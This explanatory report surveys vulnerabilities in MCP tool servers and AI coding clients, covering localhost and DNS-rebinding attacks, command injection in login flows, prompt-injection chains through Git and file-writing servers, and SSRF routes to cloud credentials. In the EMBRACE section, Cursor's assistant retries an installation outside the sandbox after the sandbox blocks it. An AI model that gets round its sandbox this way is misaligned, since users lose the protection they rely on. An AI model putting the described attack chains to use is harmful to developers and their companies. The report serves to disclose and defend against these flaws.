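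Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, found two ways to get such a request past the browser's protections. The first uses the address 0.0.0.0, which also reaches services on the local machine. Browsers had mishandled this address for 19 years, and Chromium and Firefox still had no fix in 2025. The second is DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name switches to localhost. The browser then treats the page and the Inspector as one site and lets the page's script contact the proxy, as Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* explains.

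In version 0.14.1, Anthropic changed the proxy to require a session token, a secret available to the Inspector's own interface but not to an attacker's page. The proxy also now checks the Origin header and the Host header, which names the host in the URL the browser requested. After DNS rebinding, the Host header still contains the attacker's domain name, so the proxy can refuse the request even though it arrived at the right address.

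The token matters more than the header checks, because NIST classes the flaw as missing authentication. Header checks alone would not authenticate the sender, since any program other than a browser can set those headers to any value. They add a second barrier against web pages, whose scripts cannot change what the browser puts in those headers. Lumelsky also warns that some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so upgrading the main copy may leave an old one in use.

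Oligo Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. That researcher was probably Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable, whom GitLab credits in its copy of the advisory.

OX Security's list of stdio flaws includes a similar case (CVE-2025-65720), in which a web page could reach GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, on the user's own machine.

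Some MCP servers accept connections from outside the machine they run on. Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025), of the security company Backslash, analysed the code of about half the publicly available servers. In *Threat Research*, they reported that hundreds listen on all of the machine's network interfaces, so anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could use them. Because the study examined code, it does not show how many of these servers are running on shared networks. Like the Model Context Protocol guidance, the researchers recommend using stdio for local servers or restricting access to 127.0.0.1. Restricting access to 127.0.0.1 would block other people on the network, but a page in the developer's own browser could still reach the server.

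Browser makers have begun to restrict web pages' access to local servers. Endor Labs described a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that let a malicious website send shell commands to the agent's local server. The attack worked in Firefox, but Chrome from version 142 may ask the user before a page contacts the local network. This protects users only if their browser asks and they refuse.

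### A remote server supplies the login address

Signing in to a remote MCP server often involves OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve access in a web browser without giving the program a password. The server sends the client an address, and the client asks the operating system to open it. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that opening the address can run commands if the client has not made it safe first. Many programming languages have built-in functions that generally open a browser safely, but developers sometimes use a third-party library that does not.

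#### mcp-remote

The best-known case is CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6, in a program called mcp-remote. When remote MCP servers first appeared, many hosts supported only stdio. A developer could add mcp-remote as a local stdio server, and it would pass messages on to the remote one. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the attack through an ordinary sign-in:

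1. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the remote server.
2. The server refuses the request and asks for a login.
3. mcp-remote requests the server's login details, and the server returns an address that the attacker has written to contain a command.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in a browser, and the operating system runs the command.

The official TypeScript SDK required the address to be a valid URL, but this is a weak test because a URL can also point to a program on the user's disk. mcp-remote then passed the address to a widely used package called `open`, which on Windows put it inside a command for PowerShell, a command shell. PowerShell runs some text inside a command as a further command, so an address containing such text could run code on the user's machine.

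At first, JFrog's researchers could start a program but not control its arguments. They then found an address format that gave them full control on Windows. On macOS and Linux, where `open` does not use a shell, they could start programs but had little control over what those programs did. JFrog called this the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" on a client that connects to an untrusted server. It was a demonstration against widely used software, not an attack on real users.

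The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog also recommends connecting only to trusted servers and only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. Someone on the same local network could intercept an unencrypted connection and replace the login address, even if the server is not malicious.

Newer clients that connect directly to remote servers have to handle sign-in themselves, and several repeated the mistake. In September 2025, two months after JFrog published, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* reported that a malicious server could use the sign-in process in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other clients to run code on a user's computer.

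#### OpenCode

More than a year after the mcp-remote fix, OpenCode turned out to have almost the same flaw. Like mcp-remote, it used the `open` package, which put the server's login address into a PowerShell command, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). The package's developers received a report of this behaviour in 2023 and fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode stayed on an older release. The flaw affects OpenCode 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows.

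A common defence is to accept only addresses that begin with HTTP or HTTPS. This would block an address that points to a program on disk, but not the OpenCode attack, which hides its command inside an ordinary HTTPS address. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, added this check in version 1.18.33, but the newer version of `open` fixed the flaw by quoting the address so that PowerShell treats it as plain text. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, recommends avoiding the shell altogether. A program can instead start the browser directly and pass it the address as a separate argument.

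Pillar Security also complained that Anomaly had quietly fixed this critical sign-in flaw, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). Both news reports cite Pillar Security's disclosure of 19 October and give the same affected versions and the same fix date, 28 September. A breach of OpenCode's Console, a service through which teams share access to AI models, had become public a few days earlier. Eilon Cohen, Pillar Security's head of security research, said the two were unrelated.

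The facts support the complaint. The Hacker News found that the code change is labeled a refactor and that neither it nor the release notes mention security. Anomaly didn't request a CVE or publish an advisory, so vulnerability scanners will not flag old versions, the same problem as with Plugin4Shell.

In its defence, Anomaly says that MCP servers a user has configured are "outside our trust boundary". This makes sense for a local server but much less for a remote one. A developer who adds a remote server agrees to send it requests and read its replies, and has no reason to think that signing in gives the server control of their machine. An attacker may also have taken over the server since the developer added it. A nearly identical flaw in mcp-remote received a CVE, and Anomaly itself published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode this year.

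The "critical" rating is harder to defend. Pillar Security proposed a score of 9.8, but under CVSS 3.1 a flaw that needs user interaction can score at most 9.6. According to The Hacker News, the developer has to start the sign-in, and configuring the server or opening a session does not trigger the flaw. Poireault describes the attack as needing no additional interaction or consent, which is true only once sign-in has begun. If Pillar Security used version 3.1, its score is too high, though the flaw is still serious.

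rucnyz described a separate OpenCode flaw that let a malicious MCP server run shell commands on the developer's machine. During sign-in, OpenCode starts a small web server on that machine to receive the result. The MCP server could send back an error message containing a script, which OpenCode put into a web page without neutralising it. The script then ran in a page that came from localhost. OpenCode's main interface checked where requests came from but accepted them from every localhost page, so the script could use it to run the commands.

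### A tool argument reaches Git

An MCP server that puts a tool's argument straight into a shell command lets anyone who can influence the model run commands on the machine. Naamnih and Ginzburg found dozens of servers that allowed arbitrary commands. Several of these listened on every network interface, so anyone on the same network could use them without going through a model.

The flaws in Anthropic's own Git server, `mcp-server-git`, are less obvious. The server lets an assistant use Git, and a developer can configure it to work on one repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three weaknesses:

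| CVE | What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the path in a tool call matched the configured repository | Use any Git repository on the machine |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the `git_init` tool created a new repository | Turn any folder into a repository |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether the text for `git_diff` was really an option for the Git program | Overwrite a file, usually with nothing |

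In all three, the server assumed that the model would send only sensible arguments. An attacker could change them through prompt injection.

The first two weaknesses are more serious together. An attacker could have the assistant create a repository in the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. The server's ordinary tools for reading a repository's history would then load the keys into the model's context. The attacker would still need a way to get them out.

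Running code also required the ability to write files, which many developers have enabled through Anthropic's Filesystem server or their editor. A repository's settings can name a command for Git to run on files when someone stages them (marks them for the next commit). Cyata found this method after first considering Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. A hook needs permission to run as a program, which the file-writing tools did not set, but the command named in the settings needs no such permission. The assistant would create a repository in a folder it could write to, use the file-writing tool to add the settings and a script, and then ask the Git server to stage a file, which would make Git run the script.

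This attack works even though MCP's design prevents the Git server and the Filesystem server from inspecting each other, because they share a disk and the model calls each in turn. Someone reviewing the Filesystem server alone would see it write a text file in a permitted folder, as it is designed to do. Severity scores also don't reflect the combination, because analysts score each flaw separately. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) rates the `git_init` flaw only as medium, and The Hacker News (2026) gives the path flaw 7.1 under CVSS version 3 and 6.3 under version 4.

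Cyata says its findings work on any configuration "out of the box". That claim fits reading and destroying files but not running code, which needs the second tool.

Anthropic took almost six months to deal with the reports. Cyata reported the path and `git_init` problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report that included code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted it on 10 September and published the CVEs on 17 December.

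According to INCIBE's record, version 2025.9.25 fixed the `git_init` flaw, although accounts often date all three fixes to December. Anthropic removed the tool because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories. The other two fixes came in 2025.12.18, so users need that version.

Removing `git_init` stopped the attack Cyata described. The danger probably remains, because a tool that can edit an existing repository's settings might achieve the same result without creating a new repository. Cyata notes that some ways of writing files have become more restricted since its research, and advises developers to check which servers they run together.

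### Browsers built into coding tools

Several coding tools now include a web browser so the assistant can preview a site or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in five of them under the name EMBRACE. According to *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026), the vendors had loosened the usual browser restrictions to make these features work. Only the Cursor flaw led to code execution. Three others exposed secrets stored on the developer's disk, and the one in Copilot let a page display a false address.

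| Product | What the attacker could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run code after one press of Enter | Fixed on 1 October |
| Codex | Read any file after one click | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read any file after one click | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file after one click | Anthropic accepted a report; no confirmed fix |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |

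Cursor's browser let any page put content directly into the assistant's message box, as KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) explains. The attacker's page used this to insert an installation command hidden behind a harmless-looking label. When the developer pressed Enter, the assistant tried to install a package that starts a program. Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation, and the assistant then retried the command outside the sandbox, although the page had not instructed it to. The attack does not work with every model.

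The file theft begins with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. After one click, the page can read files and send them to the attacker. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted the page to the project folder, but not the background scripts it started. Codex had no such restriction. In Forever Security's test, the attack collected SSH keys and access tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. An attacker could use these to log in to a company's servers or publish malicious packages in the developer's name, without running any code on the developer's machine.

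The false address in Copilot could make an attacker's page look like GitHub's login page. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) explains that Copilot checked only whether the text looked like a web address, not whether it matched the page being displayed. The assistant received the same false address.

Microsoft rejected the VS Code report, saying Workspace Trust already covers this risk. Anthropic gave the same reason for rejecting Forever Security's report of 23 July, then accepted one from Noma Security that arrived a day later. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone clicks "Trust" because an assistant is unusable without it, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That is an exaggeration, since a developer can still refuse. But a developer who trusts a folder expects the tool to work inside it, and has not agreed to give it access to keys stored elsewhere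 on the disk.

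## How does a tool server become a route into a private network?

Many MCP servers fetch web pages, documents or tickets for a model. If such a server fetches any address it receives, an attacker can use it for server-side request forgery (SSRF) without running any code on it.

Suppose a company runs a tool server in its cloud account, and one of the tools turns web pages into plain text. A caller sends the tool a web address. The server looks up the domain name to get an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network), requests the page from that machine and returns its text. The company also keeps a staff directory on the same network, with no login, because only the company's own machines can connect to it. An outsider cannot open the directory directly but can send its address to the tool. The request then comes from one of the company's machines, so the directory accepts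 it, and the tool returns the staff list to the outsider.

According to Syed's IETF draft, an attacker can in this way reach cloud metadata services, other services on the internal network, and programs that accept connections only from the machine they run on. On a developer's laptop, these programs can include other MCP servers that have no login.

The attacker does not always see the internal service's response. An attacker who calls the tool directly can read it in the tool's output. If planted text made a model call the tool, the response goes into the model's context, and the attacker needs another step to get it out, such as having the model include it in a request to the attacker's website. In blind SSRF, the server makes the request but never passes on the response. This is less useful for stealing data, but it can still trigger an action on an internal service that accepts simple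 requests.

### Who can supply the address

An open HTTP server lets anyone who can connect to it supply an address for it to request. Tenable found this problem in the Microsoft Learn MCP Server, which gives assistants access to Microsoft's documentation. A remote caller with no account could make it request any address, and in Tenable's test the server returned the text of Google's home page. Tenable said an attacker could get around network restrictions only in some circumstances. Because the test fetched a public page, it does not show what the server could reach inside Microsoft's network.

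A login requirement limits direct attacks to people with an account. An attacker who injects text needs no account, but the model has to follow the injected instruction, and a user usually has to start the task that leads the model to the text. For a stdio server, injected text is normally the only way an outsider can attack it.

The severity scores reflect these differences, but not in the order one might expect.

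| Flaw | Who supplies the address | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-atlassian, CVE-2026-27826 | Anyone on the same network, without a login | 8.2 |
| Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118 | A caller with a low-privilege account | 8.8 |
| Markdownify, CVE-2025-5276 | Injected text that a user's assistant reads | 7.4 |

The scores come from OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026), STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) and GCVE (2025). The Azure flaw scores highest even though the attacker must log in, because CVSS also counts the damage, and the assessors expected an attacker to be able to read, change and disrupt a great deal. Without the login requirement, it would score 9.8. The mcp-atlassian score assumes the attacker is on a neighbouring network. If an operator exposes that server to the internet, its score rises to 9.3 under the same formula.

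### MarkItDown and cloud credentials

MarkItDown is a Microsoft program that converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a plain text format that language models handle well. In January 2026, the security company BlueRock reported an SSRF flaw in MarkItDown's MCP server. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud*, the server doesn't restrict which addresses it fetches, so they can point to the internal network or to files on its own disk. Bishop Fox, another security company, traces the problem to the `convert_to_markdown` tool, which doesn't block private addresses.

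BlueRock's attack targets servers on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. The attacker gives MarkItDown the address of the cloud metadata service. Because the request comes from the machine itself, the service returns the temporary credentials of the machine's role (the account under which its programs use other Amazon services). MarkItDown converts the credentials to text and returns them to the attacker, who can use them from another computer while they remain valid.

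For this attack to work, the server must run on a cloud machine, since an ordinary laptop has no metadata service. The operator must also have given that machine a role, because otherwise the service has no credentials to return. The attacker must be able to call the tool, or influence a model that calls it, and must see the result. The damage depends on the role's privileges, as Bishop Fox notes. Petri warns of full cloud account compromise, but a role that can only read one storage folder exposes only that folder.

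The machine must also accept version 1 of Amazon's metadata service, which answers ordinary requests like those a browser sends to open a page. Version 2 requires a program to first get a session token, using a different type of request with a special header, and then include the token in every later request. MarkItDown's tool lets a caller choose the address but not the request type or headers, so the caller cannot get a token. Google's and Microsoft's clouds use a simpler check, refusing metadata requests that lack a particular header.

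Petri reports, without giving a figure, that most Amazon machines still rely on version 1. An attacker can use version 1 on any machine that still accepts it, even if the operator's own software has moved to version 2, so operators have to turn it off. Doing so protects only the metadata service, and the staff directory in the earlier example would remain exposed.

#### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading, in a statement that Petri quotes, that the scenario "does not create significant risk for our customers". The company reasoned that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it did not intend.

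This description fits a developer who runs MarkItDown on a laptop and asks it to convert an internal page, since the developer could have opened the page anyway. It does not fit a shared server, where the person supplying the address may have no right to see what the server can reach. It also does not fit injected text, where the user may only have asked for a summary of a web page and the attacker's text supplied the internal address. In both cases the attack relies on the tool's ordinary function, which is to fetch an address that somebody else supplied.

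Microsoft has a better case on the credentials, because the operator decides whether to leave version 1 on and how much access the role has. But operators can only make those choices sensibly if they know the converter will fetch anything. BlueRock estimated that 36.7% of MCP servers have a similar exposure, so the question applies to many tools besides Microsoft's.

OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes a related problem on developers' machines. While the server is running, any malicious program on the machine can use it to read files such as SSH keys and cloud credentials. OX Security rates the flaw as high severity, which seems too high. A program running under the developer's account can usually read those files itself, so the flaw mainly benefits programs with less access, such as a sandboxed program that can make network connections but can't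 open the developer's files.

### Azure MCP Server: a token sent to the attacker

The Azure MCP Server lets an assistant work with resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When the server runs in Azure, it can use a managed identity, an account that Azure gives to a program so the operator does not have to store a password. The server gets a token for that identity and attaches it to its requests.

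Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) describes another confused deputy problem, in which a low-privileged user could supply their own address and make the server send a request there with its managed identity token attached. The attacker could then use the token to act as the server and reach its storage accounts, databases or virtual machines.

Unlike the MarkItDown attack, which retrieves a secret from an internal address, this one sends a secret to a public address, so blocking private addresses would not stop it. The server has to check that a request is going to an address that belongs to Azure before attaching the token.

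The official record, reproduced by GCVE (2026), confirms that CVE-2026-26118 is an SSRF flaw that an authorised attacker can use to gain privileges. Microsoft published it on 10 March 2026 with a fix. According to STAR Labs, Microsoft judged exploitation less likely, and in June a statistical forecast put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 1%.

Users of the stable release can get the fix without moving to a test version, because Kodem's *CVE-2026-26118* lists 1.0.2 as fixed, although Blueinfy names only 2.0.0-beta.17.

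### mcp-atlassian: from a forged request to running code

Assistants often need access to Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's issue tracker and wiki. The most popular local server for this is mcp-atlassian, an unofficial open-source project with more than four million downloads. Pluto Security, which found two flaws in it, reported seeing the server in almost every environment it examined.

In its HTTP mode, mcp-atlassian accepts headers that specify which Jira or Confluence site to use. Before version 0.17.0, it accepted any address in those headers. It also listened on all network interfaces by default and required no login, so anyone on the same network could make it send requests to any address. The attacker has to supply a token along with the address, but any text works, so this step does not reveal the victim's own Atlassian credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Atlassian package*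 locates the flaw in code that handles requests before any tool runs, so a review of only the tools would have missed it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-27825, is in a tool that downloads attachments from Confluence. The caller tells the tool where to save the file, and the tool accepted any location on the disk. To run code with this flaw alone, an attacker would need an attachment with suitable contents on the Confluence site that the server uses. The SSRF flaw removes that obstacle, because the attacker can supply the site as well:

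1. The attacker connects to the server and names their own machine as the Confluence site.
2. The attacker asks the server to download an attachment and save it over a startup file, which the command shell runs whenever someone opens a terminal.
3. The server requests the attachment from the attacker's machine, which returns a file of commands.
4. The server saves the file, and the commands run the next time the user opens a terminal.

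The tools for uploading attachments would read any file the server could open, so an attacker could first have the server upload the developer's SSH keys and cloud credentials to the attacker's machine.

Pluto Security says that anyone on the local network could use two requests to run code on the machine as root (the account with full control of a system). That is the worst case, because the code runs as root only if the server does. Pluto Security says this is common in containers, where the overwritten file normally belongs to the container rather than the developer's laptop. A developer who used the server over stdio had no open port to attack.

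OSV's *CVE-2026-27825* (2026) rates the file-writing flaw 9.0 on the assumption that the attacker has a low-privilege account, but attackers didn't need an account under the default settings.

The maintainer, who leads the project alone, released version 0.17.0 on 24 February 2026, two weeks after Pluto Security first made contact. Arctic Wolf notes that Pluto Security published the technical details three days later, which left users little time to upgrade. The latest version on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-made containers, was four months old, so users who downloaded it did not get the fix.

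Pluto Security reports that the new path check in version 0.17.0 covered the two download functions. The upload tools could still read any file on the server, according to a later advisory listed by GitLab. These tools are meant to attach a file from the caller's computer, but when the caller and server are on different machines, the path refers to the server's disk. Attackers could also get around the version's new SSRF protection.

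### Why checking the address fails

The obvious defence is to refuse private addresses, but Markdownify shows how easily this check can fail. Markdownify, like MarkItDown, converts web pages and files to Markdown. In the original flaw, text that an assistant read could make the assistant call the tools for web pages, Bing searches or YouTube videos, and the server would fetch an address of the attacker's choice. The project had a function meant to recognise private addresses, but Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) describes two ways to bypass it, listed together as CVE-2025-65512.

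The function checked only the text of the address, so it could recognise a private IP address written in numbers but not a domain name that resolves to one. The server would have had to look up the domain name to detect this.

Looking it up would not have stopped the second method, which uses a redirect. A redirect is a reply, often used when a web page has moved, that tells the program to request another address. The attacker supplies the address of a public page, which passes the check. That page replies with a redirect to an internal address, and the server follows it without checking the new address.

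Sources disagree about which versions of Markdownify are still vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) lists 0.0.2 and earlier, while Snyk lists every version and reports no fix. Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.1.0*, a page on a later release, still warned of the bypass in May 2026. It is safer for users to assume that the newer releases are affected unless they have checked the code.

Even a numeric address can get past a check, because the same address can be written in several ways. The server auth-fetch-mcp had a function to block private addresses, including those in the newer IPv6 format. An IPv6 address can contain an older IPv4 address, and according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package*, the software rewrote such addresses in hexadecimal before checking them. The function did not recognise the rewritten form of the machine's own address and let it through.

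#### DNS rebinding after a careful fix

Version 0.17.0 of mcp-atlassian avoided all of these mistakes. Its check allowed only web addresses, blocked known internal names and handled IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 ones. It looked up each domain name and refused it if any result was not a public address. It also checked every redirect.

In July 2026, OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) reported that DNS rebinding could still defeat mcp-atlassian's check. The check looked up the hostname and approved its IP address, but the server looked up the hostname again when it connected. An attacker could therefore pass the check with a public address and switch to the metadata service's address before the connection. Syed's draft asks servers to validate the resolved IP address. mcp-atlassian did this, but did not make sure that it connected to the address it had validated.

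The researcher ran the project's real checking function and simulated the two lookups. The function approved the public address, and the second lookup returned the internal one. The function refused the internal address when it came from the first lookup, so the fault was in the second lookup, not in the rules. The advisory says that this test was not an attack on a running server. A real attacker would also need a DNS server that changes its answer at the right moment, and the score of 6.5, compared with 8.2 for the original flaw, accounts for that difficulty.

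Versions 0.17.0 to 0.21.1 of mcp-atlassian contain this gap, and 0.22.0 closes it. Most accounts of the software date from February or March and recommend 0.17.0, which is no longer good advice.

#### Checking at connection time

The advisory recommends pinning, in which the server looks up the domain name once, checks the resulting IP address and connects to that address without another lookup. If the attacker changes the domain's address after the check, the connection is unaffected. The server still sends the website the domain name and verifies the site's security certificate against it, so ordinary sites continue to work.

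A developer can also put the check in the code that opens the connection. By then, the software has converted every spelling of an address into the same number, which avoids the mistake in auth-fetch-mcp. Each redirect to another machine opens a new connection, so the check runs again automatically. If the server sends its requests through a proxy, however, the check has to be in the proxy, which looks up the name and opens the final connection. A firewall that blocks the server from reaching internal addresses enforces a similar rule from outside the program.

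Neither method helps when the dangerous destination is public, as with the Azure token. Both can also block legitimate use, because many companies run Jira on a private address. The mcp-atlassian developers therefore gave operators an optional list of permitted domains, which skip the lookup check. For a server that only needs to contact a few sites, such a list protects better, because an attacker's domain is not on it, whatever IP address that domain resolves to. A general web page converter would lose most of its purpose if it were limited to such a list.

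### A malicious server makes the client send the request

MCP clients also fetch addresses, and a malicious remote server can choose some of them during sign-in, as in the attack on mcp-remote. When the server rejects the client's first request, it sends the address of a document that explains how to log in. The client fetches the document, which names the login service, and then requests details from that service. All of this happens before the user sees a login page.

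In *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, Belt showed that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched the first OAuth discovery document from any address the server supplied. An attacker's server only has to refuse the connection and supply an internal address, which the client then requests from inside its own network.

Belt tested this with three programs on one machine: a malicious server, an ordinary client built with the SDK, and a program that recorded incoming requests. The client's configuration contained only the malicious server's address, but the recording program received a request from the client. According to Belt, the MCP specification requires the document to be on the same server as the MCP endpoint. The Python SDK had a function that compared the document with the server, but it checked the document's contents only after the client had fetched them.

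The malicious server does not see the reply, so this is blind SSRF. Belt suggests that cloud credentials could end up in the client's logs if a developer has turned on detailed logging, but the attacker would still need to read those logs. A laptop has no cloud credentials to fetch this way. The attack matters more for web applications that act as MCP hosts in the cloud and let users add remote servers, because a user can then send requests into the operator's network. Belt also lists Google's metadata service as a target, but it would refuse the request because the client does not send the required header.

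Belt writes that Claude Desktop, Claude Code and every other client built on the official SDKs are vulnerable. The published test covers a sample client, so the claim holds for other products only if they use the same code and have no check of their own. The user must also add the malicious server first, although Belt states that the attack happens before the user has done anything.

#### Would the proposed fix work?

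Belt proposes that the client compare the document's address with the server's and fetch the document only if both are on the same site. This check would stop the attack in the test and enforce the rule that Belt cites, but Belt is wrong to say that it would block every variant.

The attacker can host the document on the malicious server itself, where it passes the comparison, and name an internal address in it as the login service. The client then requests that address. Belt describes this second request as a way to extend the attack, but does not consider that it would still work after the fix. The comparison cannot cover the second request because a company's login service is often on a different site from its MCP server. Like a server, the client needs to check the request's destination when it connects.

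The same weakness in another project did receive a CVE. Spring AI is a framework for building AI applications in Java, and its mcp-security component fetched sign-in addresses without checking whether they were internal. OSV's *CVE-2026-45609* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.2 and lists version 0.1.9 as the fix. The flaw affects only applications that turned on dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself with a login service it has not used before. Corgea's *Spring AI MCP Security* lists the unchecked addresses, which include those of the first document and the login service, and every address the login service supplies.

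#### Have the SDKs fixed it?

Belt reported the flaw to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. Belt had published the details by April 2026, and no patch was public at the time of publication. It is unconfirmed whether the flaw has since been fixed in either SDK. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* had no entry for it in the Python SDK on 23 November, but the maintainers may have fixed it without publishing an advisory.

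They did publish advisories for two similar flaws in the Python client. In one, the client followed redirects from an MCP server to any other site and sent custom headers, which can contain an access key. In the other, a server could put a web or file address in the description of a tool's output format. The client opened that address each time it checked a result from the tool, so the server could make it request an internal page or read a local file. A fix for the sign-in requests would not have covered this flaw, because the client opened the address after sign-in, during ordinary use of the tool.

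## How many servers are exposed, and have they been attacked?

Published estimates of how many MCP servers have an SSRF flaw range from about 1% to 37%. BlueRock's *MCP Trust Registry* gives the highest figure, 36.7%. Padilla flagged 29 of 414 live servers, or 7.0%. *SAME NAME, DIFFERENT SERVER* (Kraishan, 2026) flagged 191 of 14,353 servers and, after a hand check of a sample, estimated the real share at 0.95%. Most of the gap probably comes from what each researcher counted as a flaw. Better security over time can't explain it, because all three figures date from 2026.

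### BlueRock's 36.7%

BlueRock rates the security of public MCP servers and publishes the ratings. It describes "code-level evaluations" of more than 7,500 servers, and Computer Weekly's *BlueRock forges Trust Context Engine to help developers control agentic systems* reports that BlueRock's scanning engine reads code through connections to repositories. Source code can show that a server fetches addresses without checking them, but not whether anyone runs the server or whether a stranger could reach it.

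A server whose code is public may run only on its developer's laptop, but *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a blog post, calls the servers in BlueRock's sample "publicly exposed" and calculates that more than 2,500 vulnerable ones are publicly accessible. The post keeps the word "potentially" before "vulnerable", while BlueRock's registry page and a summary by the security company CloudSEK leave it out.

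BlueRock does not define a finding, but its scanner probably flags a lot of code that could be dangerous in some circumstances, such as a tool that runs a program or fetches an address, without establishing that an attacker can control it. BlueRock reports command injection flaws in 43% of servers but critical vulnerabilities in only 9.2%, so at least about 34% of servers have a command injection flaw that it did not consider critical. A flaw that lets an outsider run commands would normally rate near the top of any severity scale.

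The figure is still useful, but it does not mean that an attacker could break into more than a third of MCP servers. BlueRock overstates its results further when it describes its 9.2% as "Nearly 1 in 10 servers your agents touch are compromised", because a vulnerable server is compromised only after somebody has attacked it.

### Padilla's test of live servers

Padilla contacted running servers instead of reading code. In four rounds in July 2026, he collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses per round from eleven sources, confirmed 640 working MCP servers and tested 414 of them. If a tool accepted a web address, he gave it the address of a cloud metadata service. He counted the server as vulnerable if its reply contained text typical of such a service or took over five seconds longer than its reply to a comparison request.

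The best-documented case is epwforge, a document-processing server. It took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that cloud credentials were accessible.

The delay suggests only that epwforge tried to connect to an address a stranger had supplied, which is the SSRF flaw, not that there were credentials to steal. A metadata service normally answers within a fraction of a second, and a wait of several seconds is what one would expect if nothing answered and the program eventually gave up. Elsewhere in the paper, Padilla makes only this narrower claim and adds that he retrieved no metadata. The test can also miss flaws, because a server that reached the metadata service quickly but returned only a status message would pass.

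Padilla's test for SSRF flagged the 29 servers, but he has not yet published how often the test is right. He checked some findings by hand, and 68 of them, covering all types of flaw, became security advisories. Forty-nine of those advisories were still confidential when he wrote, so outsiders could not check most of them.

His sample also over-represents open servers. He excluded 226 of the 640 because they refused his requests, replied in an unusable form or had gone offline. A server that rejects requests from unknown clients is harder to attack, so the rate among all internet-facing servers is probably lower than 7%. The study did not cover stdio servers.

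### Kraishan's correction, step by step

In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the whole official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A program searched the code for 31 text patterns associated with eight types of weakness. Three of the patterns were for SSRF, which Kraishan calls "unvalidated outbound fetch".

A pattern search raises many false alarms, because it can't follow what a program does. Kraishan therefore drew 42 flagged findings of each type, judged each one by hand against written rules, and used the share that were real (the precision) to correct the count. For SSRF, 30 of the 42 were real:

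flagged share = 191 ÷ 14,353 = 1.33%

precision = 30 ÷ 42 = 71.4%

corrected share = 1.33% × 71.4% = 0.95%

This amounts to about 136 servers. Kraishan gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.75% to 1.10%.

The same correction has a much larger effect on command injection. The program flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, but 7 of the 42 findings checked (16.7%) were real. Multiplying 1.06% by 16.7% gives 0.18%, or about 25 servers. SSRF is therefore about five times as common as command injection after the correction, although the program flagged the two flaws at almost the same rate.

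The patterns for command injection did badly because they detect code that runs a command, but not whether an outsider's text reaches that command. Often the command is fixed, or the program has already checked the input. Patterns for SSRF have a similar weakness, but a fetching tool is usually meant to request whatever address it receives, so a match is less likely to be harmless.

#### What the 0.95% leaves out

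The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add flaws that the program missed, so Kraishan treats the result as a lower bound. To look for missed flaws, he read 120 files in which the program had found nothing. Two contained a real weakness, but neither was SSRF. With a sample this small, up to about 3% of such files could still contain SSRF that the program missed. The estimated share of servers with SSRF is only about 1%, so the true share could be considerably higher.

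The program read at most 40 files per project and skipped very large ones, so it could have missed flaws in big projects. One person made all the judgements and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the estimate further. About a third of the servers in the registry had no code to scan, and Kraishan excluded them instead of assuming they were safe.

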